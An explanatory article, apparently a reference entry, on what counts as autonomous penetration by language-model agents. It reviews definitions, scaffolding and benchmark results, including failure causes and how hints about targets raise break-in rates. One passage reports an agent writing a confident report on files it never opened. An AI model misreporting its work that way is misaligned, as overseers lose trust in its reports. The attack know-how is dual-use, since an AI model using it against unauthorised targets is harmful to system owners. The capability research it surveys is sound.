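# What counts as autonomous penetration by language-model agents

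## Penetration tests, shells and code execution

In autonomous penetration, a large language model breaks into a computer system by itself. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes text in reply to a prompt. Once engineers connect a model to the software that security professionals use, it can search a remote machine for weaknesses, choose one and exploit it. This worries safety researchers because controlling someone else's machine is often the first step towards larger harm, such as stealing data or halting a service. Most of the vocabulary comes from penetration testing, an older trade in which people break into systems with the owner's permission.

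### Tests, scans and crimes

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack that finds weaknesses in a system by exploiting them. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, so permission is what separates a test from a crime. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is meant to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits several kinds of conduct that involve unauthorised access. A tester may need permission from more than one party. The British government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires a team to get explicit consent from any outside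 supplier whose software it wants to review.

A vulnerability scanner is a program that lists the machines on a network, identifies the software they run and compares the results with a database of known flaws. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scanner checks only whether a flaw might exist, while a penetration tester exploits the flaw to confirm that it does. The tester may also find that two minor flaws add up to a serious one, and most penetration tests look for such combinations. Penetration testing takes more labour and carries more risk than scanning, since a real attack can damage the system under test.

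### One server and its two services

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network. For example, a small theatre might have a server that runs two network services, which are programs that wait for requests: a web application that sells tickets and a database that stores customers' names and orders. Other computers find the server by its IP address, a number that works like a street address, and use a port number to specify which service they want. Encrypted web traffic usually goes to port 443, and many databases of the common MySQL type use port 3306. In this example, the theatre has left both ports open to the internet, although a careful administrator would let only the web application connect to the database.

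A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of one. A publicly known flaw usually gets an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people call both the entry and the flaw a CVE. CVE-2018-7600, for instance, is a flaw in Drupal, a program for building websites. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists.

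Suppose the theatre's database is up to date, but nobody has updated the ticket application for three years. The application accepts files from visitors, and the old version has a CVE that, under certain conditions, causes it to run a visitor's file as a program instead of just storing it.

### The stages of an attack

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers settle permission and limits during planning, and tell the owner what to fix during reporting. The break-in happens during discovery and attack.

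The test begins with reconnaissance. The tester scans the theatre's IP address, sees that ports 443 and 3306 are open, and tries to learn which program and version is running on each. The tester then looks for a weakness by comparing those versions with public catalogues and personal experience, and has to decide which of the two services is worth attacking. NIST observed that manual testers find new or obscure flaws that scanners miss, though far more slowly. On the theatre's server, the ticket application is the one worth attacking, and any time the tester spends on the database is wasted.

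The tester then tries to exploit the flaw by sending the ticket application a request that triggers it, and checks whether the attack worked. It often fails, perhaps because the version is slightly different or a setting blocks the attack. NIST advises the tester to then try another flaw found during discovery. Even a successful exploit may reveal only a little more about the network, which is why NIST's diagram of the process has an arrow from the attack phase back to discovery.

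Depending on their goal, an intruder with access to the theatre's server might copy the customer records, seek more rights on the same machine (privilege escalation), or use the server to reach the box-office computers behind it (lateral movement). Lateral movement matters to defenders because a firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside world, may shield the box-office computers from the internet but not from a server they already exchange data with.

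### From a flaw to a command

A shell is an interface through which a user types commands for a computer to run. The theatre's administrator uses one to install updates and read log files. An intruder who obtains a shell can also run commands, within whatever rights the intruder has gained.

Arbitrary code execution is the ability to run any commands or programs one chooses on a machine. It is usually called remote code execution when an attacker gains that ability over a network. The flaw in the ticket application allows this, because a stranger anywhere can send a file that the application then runs on the theatre's server. A shell is the convenient next step, because it lets the intruder issue further commands without triggering the flaw each time.

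Firewalls commonly block unexpected connections from outside but let the server open its own, for example to download updates. Attackers therefore often use a reverse shell, in which code running on the compromised server connects to the attacker's machine and the attacker sends commands through that connection.

Serious harm does not always require code execution. NIST describes a web application that puts whatever a visitor types into a database query without filtering it. A visitor can then type database commands and have the database run them, an attack called SQL injection. On the theatre's server, this might expose every customer's address, even though the intruder would be giving commands only to the database. Some databases also give an intruder a way to reach the rest of the machine, but many do not.

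An intruder's code starts with the rights of the program it came in through, so code execution may not give control of the whole server. If the theatre's ticket application runs under a limited account, the intruder can read the application's files, which probably include the database password, and so can reach the customer records at once. Creating new users or switching off the server's logging requires administrator rights, and getting those takes a second weakness, such as a flaw in the core of the operating system or a carelessly protected file. If the application runs as administrator, the first exploit gives the intruder those rights immediately. Some studies of break-ins use "full compromise" for any shell, while others require administrator rights.

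### What the tester knows, and where people practise

In a black-box test, the attacker starts with no inside knowledge of the target, such as its source code or configuration. In NIST's description of a test simulating an outside attacker, the testers receive little more than the target's IP addresses. In a white-box test, the owner gives the testers details in advance. *Penetration testing*, guidance from Jisc, which runs the British universities' network, lists network diagrams and descriptions of the hardware, operating system and applications. Both count as penetration tests. NIST's online glossary gives one definition of penetration testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks and another in which they use "all available documentation", including source code.

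People learn and compare these skills on purpose-built targets. In a capture-the-flag task, a player has to find a piece of hidden text, called the flag, often in a file the player can open only after a successful attack. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. It usually has several machines, so a player has to move from one to the next.

### How a language model becomes an agent

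Older attack software does what its operator tells it, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls such tools passive instruments. For example, Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, runs the exploit a person has picked against the target they have named. A language model on its own does even less. It only produces text, so it can describe how to scan a server but cannot send requests to one.

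Scaffolding closes that gap. It is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, memory, tools and a loop. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A user sets a goal. The model reviews what it has learned so far, plans, and writes its next action. The scaffolding turns that text into a tool call, runs the tool, and returns the output, including any error messages, to the model as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or the researchers' time limit runs out. An agent is a model that calls tools in such a loop and uses the results to choose its next action.

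On the theatre's server, the loop might run like this. The agent has the IP address and the goal of obtaining a shell. Its first action is a scan, and the observation is a list of two open ports. It then uses a second tool to identify the web application and its version, which is old. The model connects that version with a known flaw and tries an exploit, which fails with an error about a wrong setting. The agent can use the error to correct the setting and try again, whereas a fixed script would stop or move on to the next item on its list.

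Memory is the weak part of this arrangement. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and scanning tools produce a great deal of text. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) assumes a window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If fixed instructions take up 12,000 tokens and each phase of a test adds about 28,000, the record of the first phase drops out during the seventh. Noumi and colleagues saw the effect on a platform they had built, when an agent near the end of a long run wrote a confident report on files it had never opened. The usual remedy is to keep summaries in place of the full record. The scaffolding that Luo and colleagues built keeps the last three turns word for word and has the model condense everything earlier.

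### Why "autonomous" needs a definition

Vendors and researchers call very different systems "autonomous". In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains that vendors sell automated scanners as autonomous. Borrowing a distinction from robotics, he calls a machine automated if it carries out predefined steps and autonomous if it adapts to situations its designers never programmed. His scale based on this distinction has six levels. At level 1, a person makes every decision and tools only execute. At level 2, a model suggests actions and a person takes them. Level 3 systems run whole attack sequences in well-defined situations. Level 4 systems attempt a complete security assessment, including proposals for repair, under human oversight. Level 5 systems need no human under any conditions.

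His main example is XBOW, a commercial system that its maker advertised as fully autonomous, with no need for human input. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws in their software. But the company's security staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not at level 5 if a person can veto its results at any point. In June 2025 he concluded that no level 5 system existed, though he has a stake in the matter because his firm develops a competing tool. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) still uses the scale and places current systems at levels 3 and 4, because a human must review a finding before anyone submits it.

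An agent could take over the theatre's server without human help and still miss level 5 because someone reads its report afterwards. The scale grades the whole job of a security tester, from planning to repair, so a low grade is poor evidence that a system needs human help to break in.

*APT-Agent* (2026) applies the label more broadly, presenting a system as fully autonomous because a person supplies only the target's IP address. No one intervenes during a run, but the system moves through stages that its designers fixed, and hand-written software checks the model's choice of exploit against a table and corrects it. Versions of the same product can also differ in autonomy. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two generations of PentestGPT, an influential penetration-testing system, of which only the newer runs without a human in the loop.

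Noumi and colleagues propose to replace the label with a measurement. They record the sequence of actions that a system takes, P, and the sequence of observations that it receives, O, and define

$$\alpha = \frac{I(P;O)}{H(P)}$$

Here H(P), the entropy of the plan, measures how much the actions vary from run to run, and I(P;O), the mutual information, measures how much of that variation the observations explain. A pipeline that always runs the same three tools in the same order has no variation, so by convention it scores 0, regardless of how capable its model is. A system whose observations fully determine its actions scores 1. One can estimate the score from logs by comparing repeated runs on one target with runs on many different targets.

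The measure does expose a fixed script presented as an agent. But a simple list of rules, such as "if the database port is open, run the database scanner", would score 1, because its actions follow entirely from observations. A language model that tries different things on the same server on different days would score lower. The measure also does not show whether a person intervened partway through, or whether anyone got into the server.

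Luo and colleagues define autonomous penetration as a model gaining a shell on a remote server without human intervention or task-specific guidance. Task-specific guidance means any information or instructions about the particular target or attack.

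## A working definition and the 300-server test built on it

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Fudan University in Shanghai, reach that definition in two steps. They first define a penetration task without mentioning AI, then make the attacker a language model. They wrote both definitions for a test in which 19 models tried to break into 300 servers, and the details of the test clarify much of what the wording leaves unclear.

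### The two definitions

The first definition describes an ordinary black-box penetration test of one server. The server runs several network services, at least one of which has an exploitable flaw, and its standard protections against memory attacks are on. The attacker has to identify the vulnerable service, exploit it and check that the exploit worked. A successful attack may leak data, cause financial loss or fully compromise the server.

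The second definition keeps this server, but only the most severe outcome counts. It defines autonomous penetration as the ability of a language model within an AI system, assisted by tools, to carry out penetration tests against remote servers independently. The model must work "without any task-specific instructions or handcrafted penetration-oriented guidance" and end up with a shell that allows arbitrary code execution and full control of the target. Luo and colleagues chose this outcome because a break-in is often the first step towards a seriously harmful cyberattack, and several international statements on AI safety treat such attacks by autonomous AI systems as a red line.

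### What each clause excludes

The clause about tools excludes very little. The agent in the test has a collection of ready-made exploits, so it does not have to discover a flaw or write an exploit itself. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got into a server through a flaw that became public about three months after the model's training data ended, because Metasploit already had an exploit for it. The definition does exclude a model that only shows knowledge of hacking, for example by passing a written security exam or explaining to someone how to attack the theatre's ticket application.

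The target must be a remote server, so attacks that begin on the machine itself do not count. *AutoPT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier experiments that connected a model to a vulnerable Linux machine and tested only privilege escalation, which would not qualify. An agent that starts with a clerk's login to the theatre's server and makes itself administrator has done something dangerous, but it does not qualify either, because it has not broken in from outside.

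The word "independently" excludes any system that needs a person during the attack. In the original PentestGPT, for example, the model suggested the next step, and a human tester carried it out and reported back. Small human contributions can hide large gaps in what the model can do. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen et al., 2025) tested a version in which software did the tester's copying and pasting. This version got into none of 230 servers. In more than half of its attempts, it wrote scanning commands with a placeholder instead of the target's address, which a human tester would have corrected without thinking. In the test that Luo and colleagues ran, people still choose the target, state the goal, start the run and stop it when time is up.

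The ban on guidance covers facts about the target, such as which services it runs or where its weak point is. It also covers hand-written attack routines, even general ones that would suit any server. Prompting the agent to scan every port before it tries an exploit, for example, would break the rule. The agent in the test does receive a role and a goal, and it is debatable whether those count as guidance.

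The definition requires the attack to end in a shell, so it excludes some harmful outcomes, such as using SQL injection to copy the addresses of the theatre's customers or crashing the ticket application. The test also requires less than "full control". Luo and colleagues accept a shell with any rights, and describe their measure as initial access to one machine. Mai and colleagues recorded administrator rights separately. Their agent, running on the model Qwen3-30B, had them on 56 of the 118 servers where it obtained a shell.

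### An earlier definition, and a close relative

In November 2024, Wu and colleagues defined a similar task, end-to-end penetration testing, as the entire process of an automated test "without human involvement and that automatically adapts to various environments". The later definition has the same condition on human involvement. The requirement to adapt excludes a fixed script.

This wording does not limit what the agent may know beforehand. Wu and colleagues' system, AutoPT, receives the target's IP address, the port and a written goal, which may name the program to attack. It then moves through fixed stages, and each stage that a model handles has a hand-written prompt. An agent can adapt well under these conditions and still not meet the 2026 definition, because the port, the goal and the prompts all count as guidance. Luo and colleagues do not mention adaptation, but an agent that knows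 only an IP address must adapt to succeed.

The two groups also count different outcomes. For each of its 20 flaws, the AutoPT benchmark specifies a piece of text that should appear only if the attack has worked. It could not use a shell as the common goal because some of the flaws don't let an attacker read files or run arbitrary commands. Wu and colleagues use "entire process" to mean scanning, reconnaissance and exploitation, and leave out whatever a tester does after the break-in. With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, their system completed 41% of the attempts, compared with 22% for the same model in a plain loop. Neither figure is comparable with the rates from the 300-server test.

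Nakatani (2025), in *RapidPen*, comes closer to the later wording. His system starts from a single IP address, works without human intervention and stops when it obtains a shell. He calls this task "IP-to-Shell". He tested the system on one practice machine, where it obtained a shell in 60% of runs when it could reuse records of earlier successes. Each run took 200 to 400 seconds and cost roughly 30 to 60 US cents. He describes the result as an initial foothold, a more modest name than "full control" for the same end point.

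### Three complaints about earlier tests

Luo and colleagues justify a new test by pointing to faults they see in existing ones, the first being secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic report attacks on cyber ranges in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models, but leave out much of the detail about the scaffolding, targets, vulnerabilities and scoring. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests or tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier network. Luo and colleagues have released their own scaffolding and evaluation data.

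They also find most published targets unrealistic. Many benchmarks are capture-the-flag tasks, and real intruders are not looking for a flag in a file. This matters less if the agent can read the flag only after gaining a shell, because it has then done the same work as an intruder. Their stronger objection is that many targets have exactly one service, so the agent never has to decide what to attack. On the theatre's server, that would mean removing the database and leaving only the outdated ticket application. Mai and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters when they tried an older system, VulnBot, on servers with up to eight services. It succeeded 27 times across four models, and 21 of those successes were on servers with four services or fewer, which made up 130 of the 230 targets.

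The remaining complaint is that earlier tests give the agent too much information. AutoPenBench, a set of 33 practice targets, often supplies hints along with the task. For one target, the instructions include the administrator's username and password, the location of the flag and the name of the attack program to open. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, gives the port, the detailed objective of the attack and sometimes the steps.

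Mai and colleagues measured how much such hints help. They cut the AutoPenBench instructions down to the network range and the goal of finding the flag. VulnBot, running on DeepSeek-V3, then solved 3 of the 33 tasks instead of 9. Their own system, TermiAgent, fell from 15 to 8 with the same model. Two thirds of VulnBot's successes and about half of TermiAgent's had depended on information that an outside attacker would not normally have.

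*Shell or Nothing* had already addressed the complaints about realism and hints. It shares five authors with the 2026 paper, which does not cite it. Its benchmark has 510 servers with up to seven secure services each, and an agent succeeds by obtaining a shell. Of the 30 flaws in the later test, 27 come from this benchmark, and the 14 secure services are identical. The agents differ much more. Mai and colleagues gave theirs a custom exploit library and a memory designed for penetration testing. Luo and colleagues used a plain agent so that differences in the results would come from the models.

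### Building the servers

Luo and colleagues chose 30 flaws from the CVEs published between 2015 and 2025. Each one affects free, open-source software, allows remote code execution and can be reproduced reliably in a laboratory. The affected programs range from Drupal to Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to NIST's *CVE-2017-7494*, for example, some versions of the file-sharing program Samba let an attacker upload a file to a shared folder and make the server run it. All 30 flaws are public knowledge, so the test measures how well a model exploits software that nobody has updated, not whether it can find a zero-day.

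The secure services are the latest stable versions of 14 widely used programs, including the database MySQL, the web server nginx and SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely. Luo and colleagues assume these are secure because nobody has published an exploitable flaw in them. For each of the 30 vulnerable programs, they built five servers that combined it with one secure service (Tier 1) and five that combined it with three (Tier 2), for a total of 150 servers in each tier. They chose the secure services at random, and drew again if two services needed the same port, would not run together or repeated an earlier combination. A Tier 1 server is much like the theatre's, which had one outdated program and one secure one.

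Each server is a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a small separate computer. The agent runs in a second container, and a private network connects the two. The researchers replace both containers with fresh ones after every attempt, so no attempt benefits from damage done in an earlier one. Nobody defends the server. Luo and colleagues point out that real networks often have active defences and honeypots (decoys set up to attract intruders), which would affect the success rates.

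### One attempt from start to finish

The agent begins with a prompt of a few sentences that describes it as an experienced penetration tester, states that the work is authorised, gives the IP addresses of its own machine and the target, and asks for a reverse shell. It has no web search or vulnerability database. Its three main tools are Nmap, which scans ports and identifies the services behind them; WhatWeb, which identifies the software behind a website; and Metasploit. The model learns what Nmap and WhatWeb can do from their help text.

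Luo and colleagues wrote their own scaffolding because the elaborate prompts and workflows in existing coding-agent frameworks might steer the attack. Their scaffolding runs the usual loop of planning, acting and observing. It replaces older turns with summaries of what the agent has found, what it has done, which errors it met and where the task stands, so that the agent does not repeat a failed attempt.

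A run ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a limit, for which Luo and colleagues give 40 minutes or 40 steps as examples. They confirm success by checking whether the AI system is maintaining a process that can interact with a shell on the target, rather than relying on the agent's own claim. Each model attacks each server three times, for 17,100 runs in all. At least one success in the three attempts counts as penetrating that server, which produces higher rates than a single attempt would.

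In one successful run, Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B attacked a Tier 2 server whose vulnerable service was the database program CouchDB. The agent first tried to log in through SSH with a default password. When that and two changes to the attack failed, it concluded that SSH was probably secure and turned to the database. It tried two versions of an exploit that should have suited CouchDB, but neither worked. It then tried a different CouchDB exploit from Metasploit, which failed because the port the agent had picked on its own machine for the incoming connection was already in use. The agent picked another port, repeated the attack and got a reverse shell.

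Six attempts failed before this one worked, and the agent had no prewritten rules for deciding what to do after each error. It took the SSH errors as a reason to change services, the first CouchDB errors as a reason to change exploits, and the last error as a reason to change one setting.

### Results for 19 models

Every model got into some of the servers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, getting into 104 of the 150 servers in Tier 1 (69.3%) and 103 of the 150 in Tier 2 (68.7%). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did worst and got into 18 (12.0%) and 16 (10.7%). The table gives a selection of the results.

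| Model | Released | Tier 1 (one secure service) | Tier 2 (three secure services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
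| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The paper appeared in June 2026, but all 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models now in use. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and Moonshot cannot withdraw it.

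Luo and colleagues suggest that models may have had this capability as early as September 2024. Their own results suggest an even earlier date, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released in June 2024, got into 18.0% of the Tier 1 servers. But they ran these old models in new scaffolding, with exploits added to Metasploit later, so an attacker in 2024 would not have had the same set-up. The set-up matters, because when Wu and colleagues asked ten models in 2024 to run a vulnerability scanner in a simple loop, only three completed the task, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B was among the seven that did not.

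Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often. For the 14 models that had a score on LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability, Luo and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between that score and the success rate. This correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It was 0.886 for Tier 1 and 0.830 for Tier 2. Squaring these values shows that a straight line accounts for about 78% and 69% of the variation between models. They conclude that developers who improve their models in general are also making them better at breaking in, while paying too little attention to misuse. That seems right, but 14 models are too few to identify which ability is responsible. Newer models tend to be better at both reasoning and handling tools, and either could explain the pattern.

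The extra secure services made little difference to the average success rate, which was 38.9% in Tier 1 and 36.2% in Tier 2. The gap is about 2.7 percentage points, or about 7.3% in relative terms, which is the figure Luo and colleagues give. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell by 12 points in Tier 2, while four models did slightly better there. Luo and colleagues examined two of the four, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax M2.1, and attributed their improvement to chance. Wherever one of these two models had failed in Tier 1 and succeeded in Tier 2, it had succeeded in only one of its three runs.

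The confidence intervals for Qwen3-235B run from 15.5% to 28.6% in Tier 1 and from 19.1% to 32.9% in Tier 2, so they overlap heavily. If anything, they are too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the 150 servers in a tier are independent trials. Each flaw appears on five of those servers, and a model that can exploit it on one can often exploit it on the other four.

In the earlier test by Mai and colleagues, secure services did not consistently hinder the agent either, at least when the agent was good at the task. TermiAgent with Qwen3-30B got into 20 of 50 servers that had two services, and 36 of 50 that had eight. The extra services are unlikely to have helped. The researchers drew each group of 50 separately, so the eight-service group may have contained easier flaws.

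### Why attempts failed

Luo and colleagues also read the records of failed runs and sorted the failures by cause. Inadequate tools account for 46% of the failures and misuse of the tools for 42%. They call misuse the most significant factor, although it ranks second in their count.

The tools fell short in two ways. Sometimes WhatWeb could not identify the vulnerable program. On servers running ThinkPHP, a framework for building websites, it reported only a generic application written in PHP, and the agent used up its time guessing what the application was. In other cases Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw, as with CVE-2023-51467 in the business software OFBiz. Luo and colleagues say this made a break-in impossible. If so, no model could have broken into ten of the 300 servers.

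GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, has exploited that flaw with better tools. It reached the goal in three of five attempts at the flaw in the AutoPT benchmark, where Wu and colleagues gave it web search, a browser and a command line on a machine full of attack software. The goal was a piece of text rather than a shell, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that some of the failures in the 300-server test are weak evidence of what the models can do.

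Misuse of the tools often began with the first scan. By default, Nmap checks only the 1,000 most common ports for each protocol, according to Nmap's *Port Specification and Scan Order*. On one server, this default scan found SSH but missed the vulnerable program, a database called Redis, which was using a less common port. The agent assumed it had seen everything and attacked SSH. Partial results misled agents more than empty ones, since agents often went on to scan every port when a default scan found nothing.

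Other agents found the right service but misused Metasploit. Some searched for an exploit by the program's exact version number and got no results, because the entry they needed listed only the program's name. Some chose the wrong exploit for the right program and kept adjusting its settings instead of trying another. Others picked the right exploit but combined it with code that needed a utility the target did not have.

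In the remaining 12% of failures, the most common problem was that the agent had a full list of services but spent its time on a secure one. This happened more often in Tier 2, where three of every four services were secure. Some agents kept scanning long after they had enough information. A few runs ended early because a tool returned more text than the model's context window could hold.

Luo and colleagues conclude that tools and their use, rather than reasoning, mainly limit the strongest models. That is convincing where Metasploit had no suitable exploit, but less so for the 42%. An agent that searches too narrowly, gets no results and does not think to broaden the search has made a reasoning error, even though the error appears in its tool use. Better tools would prevent some of these failures, but so would a better model with the same three tools.

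## What the agent is told before it starts

Some runs in the 300-server test might have succeeded if someone had given the agent one more fact. The agent that overlooked Redis lacked a port number, and the agents that could not identify ThinkPHP lacked the program's name. Such facts can make a break-in much easier, so "without task-specific guidance" works better as one end of a scale than as a yes-or-no condition.

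### From an address to a worked solution

The table applies such a scale to the theatre's server. Each row includes the help in the rows above it and adds more.

| What the agent knows at the start | On the theatre's server | Work this saves |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | The server's IP address | None |
| Address and port | The target is the service on port 443 | Finding the services and choosing one to attack |
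| Service and version | The name of the ticket application and its three-year-old version | Identifying the software |
| Vulnerability description | Under certain conditions, the application runs files that visitors upload | Finding the flaw |
| Attack steps | Find the upload page, send a file that opens a reverse shell, make the server run it | Planning the attack |
| Worked solution | The exact file and requests that succeeded on an identical server | Nearly everything except repeating the attack and checking the result |

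Only the first row fits the definition Luo and colleagues use. Earlier tests fall in lower rows. For example, AutoPT gives its agent a port, and AutoPenBench's instructions sometimes include steps.

The value of each fact depends on the target and the agent's tools. A port number saves little work on a server with one open port, but on the theatre's server it keeps the agent from wasting time on the database. A version number is very useful to an agent with web search, which can look up the flaws in that version, while an agent without web search has to recall them from its training.

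### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of the vulnerability description. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are public but that the system's owner has not yet fixed. Fourteen had CVE entries and the other came from an academic paper. The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code, connected by 91 lines of code.

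Given the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle. The descriptions probably also helped it exploit the flaws, for instance by naming the part of the program to attack. The agent took about as many actions without a description (21.3 on average) as with one (24.3), although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limited context window was partly responsible, and suggest that better planning would help.

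At least four of the 15 flaws allow cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser instead of on the server. The 87% would therefore not be a rate of autonomous penetration even if the agent had not been given the descriptions.

### The two settings of CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for this comparison. It contains 40 web application flaws from a six-week period in May and June 2024, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The agent receives the flaw's official description in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting.

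The name "zero-day" is misleading here because every flaw in the benchmark is public; the agent just isn't given the description. Besides an address, the agent receives the port, basic instructions for services that have no ordinary web page, and eight acceptable goals, such as crashing the site or logging in as its administrator. This extra information puts the zero-day setting slightly below the table's second row.

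Zhu and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, allowing 30 steps per attempt and five attempts per flaw. Their results section reports best success rates of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but their introduction gives 13% as the best one-day rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

One framework, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the official one. In a payroll program, for example, the official flaw was on a page that lists payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through a flaw in the login form. A description can draw an agent away from an easier route. An agent can also ignore what it is told. Another framework, Cy-Agent, tended to scan every port even though its instructions named the right one.

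### Measurements from 2026

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a later version of CVE-Bench with four models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of the 40 flaws that a plain agent exploited in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | One attempt, no description | One attempt, with description | 16 attempts, no description | 16 attempts, with description |
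|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 27.5% |

In a single attempt, the description added 2 to 8 percentage points. Over 16 attempts, it added 12.5 points for three of the models and 17.5 for Kimi-K2.5. Without a description, repeating the attack hardly helped, presumably because an agent that has missed a flaw once tends to search the same places again. An agent that knows about the flaw can use the extra attempts to get the exploit right.

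Fan and colleagues then tried to make failed attempts more useful by having a model diagnose each failure and rewrite parts of the agent's scaffolding for the same target. With up to 16 attempts and no description, Kimi-K2.5 reached 37.5%, the same as the plain agent had achieved with a description. The description no longer made a difference to Qwen3-235B's total, which was 32.5% with or without it. The rewritten prompts contain a lot of information about the target, but like a human intruder's notes from the previous evening, they are not guidance under the definition, because the system worked them out from the target's own responses.

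Stronger models need the descriptions even less. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports a 90% success rate on CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting, averaged over single attempts, up from 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent had to probe each application remotely, without seeing the source code. A description could have raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by at most ten points. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, on an earlier version of the benchmark than Fan and colleagues used, so the results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's experts also consider these flaws relatively straightforward. Still, it was reasonable in 2024 to conclude that agents depend on being told about the flaw, and that conclusion no longer holds for the best models on this kind of target.

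The same system card describes a similar change in an exercise where earlier models had needed much more detailed help. On a simulated network, the agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its flaw and exploit it. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

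### Systems that start from an address

Nakatani's RapidPen needs only an IP address from its user, but in the ten runs that gave its 60% success rate, it could also search two records of earlier successful attacks. Both records came from Blue, a practice machine on the training site Hack The Box. The target, Legacy, is another practice machine on that site with the same flaw in its file-sharing service. In ten further runs without the records, RapidPen succeeded three times.

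When a scan revealed the flaw on Legacy, RapidPen retrieved a record from Blue. The model then copied the successful step into its plan, replacing Blue's address with Legacy's. Because RapidPen had already found the flaw, the record mainly saved it from having to choose and set up an exploit.

Such a record counts as guidance because it is close to a worked solution for this attack. The line between guidance and experience is harder to draw, since experienced testers also reuse what worked before. Notes from hundreds of unrelated jobs would count as experience. But both records in RapidPen's library solved the exact flaw under test, so whoever filled the library had in effect already picked the answer. Nakatani expects such records to transfer less well to more varied targets.

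The 30% rate is therefore closer to measuring autonomous penetration, although even in those runs the system could consult 148 pages from a public hacking handbook. The records may have helped less than the two rates suggest, because with ten runs on each side, a gap this large could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.37). In all four failures with the records, the system produced commands that were wrong or would not run.

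*AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) describes another system whose user supplies only an address. Ordinary code first scans every port, identifies the programs and their versions, and looks up their known flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The model, GPT-4o, starts with the results. On the theatre's server, these would include both services and probably the ticket application's CVE.

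Whether AutoPentest starts from an address alone depends on whether we judge the system or the model. The theatre's owner would care about the whole system, since an attacker could run all of it. But a success would be weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the model did not decide to scan or work out which flaws to look up. The definition Luo and colleagues use rules out such a hand-written routine.

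Henke divided the official solutions to three Hack The Box machines into subtasks. Even with the head start, AutoPentest completed only 15% to 26% of them in its best runs. A person who copied commands from ChatGPT and pasted back the output did almost as well. On a machine called Broker, AutoPentest completed two of ten subtasks, and the break-in was the fifth. Henke often saw the system identify the right next step and then fail to carry it out, so information about the flaw was not enough for GPT-4o.

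### Naming a goal and naming a method

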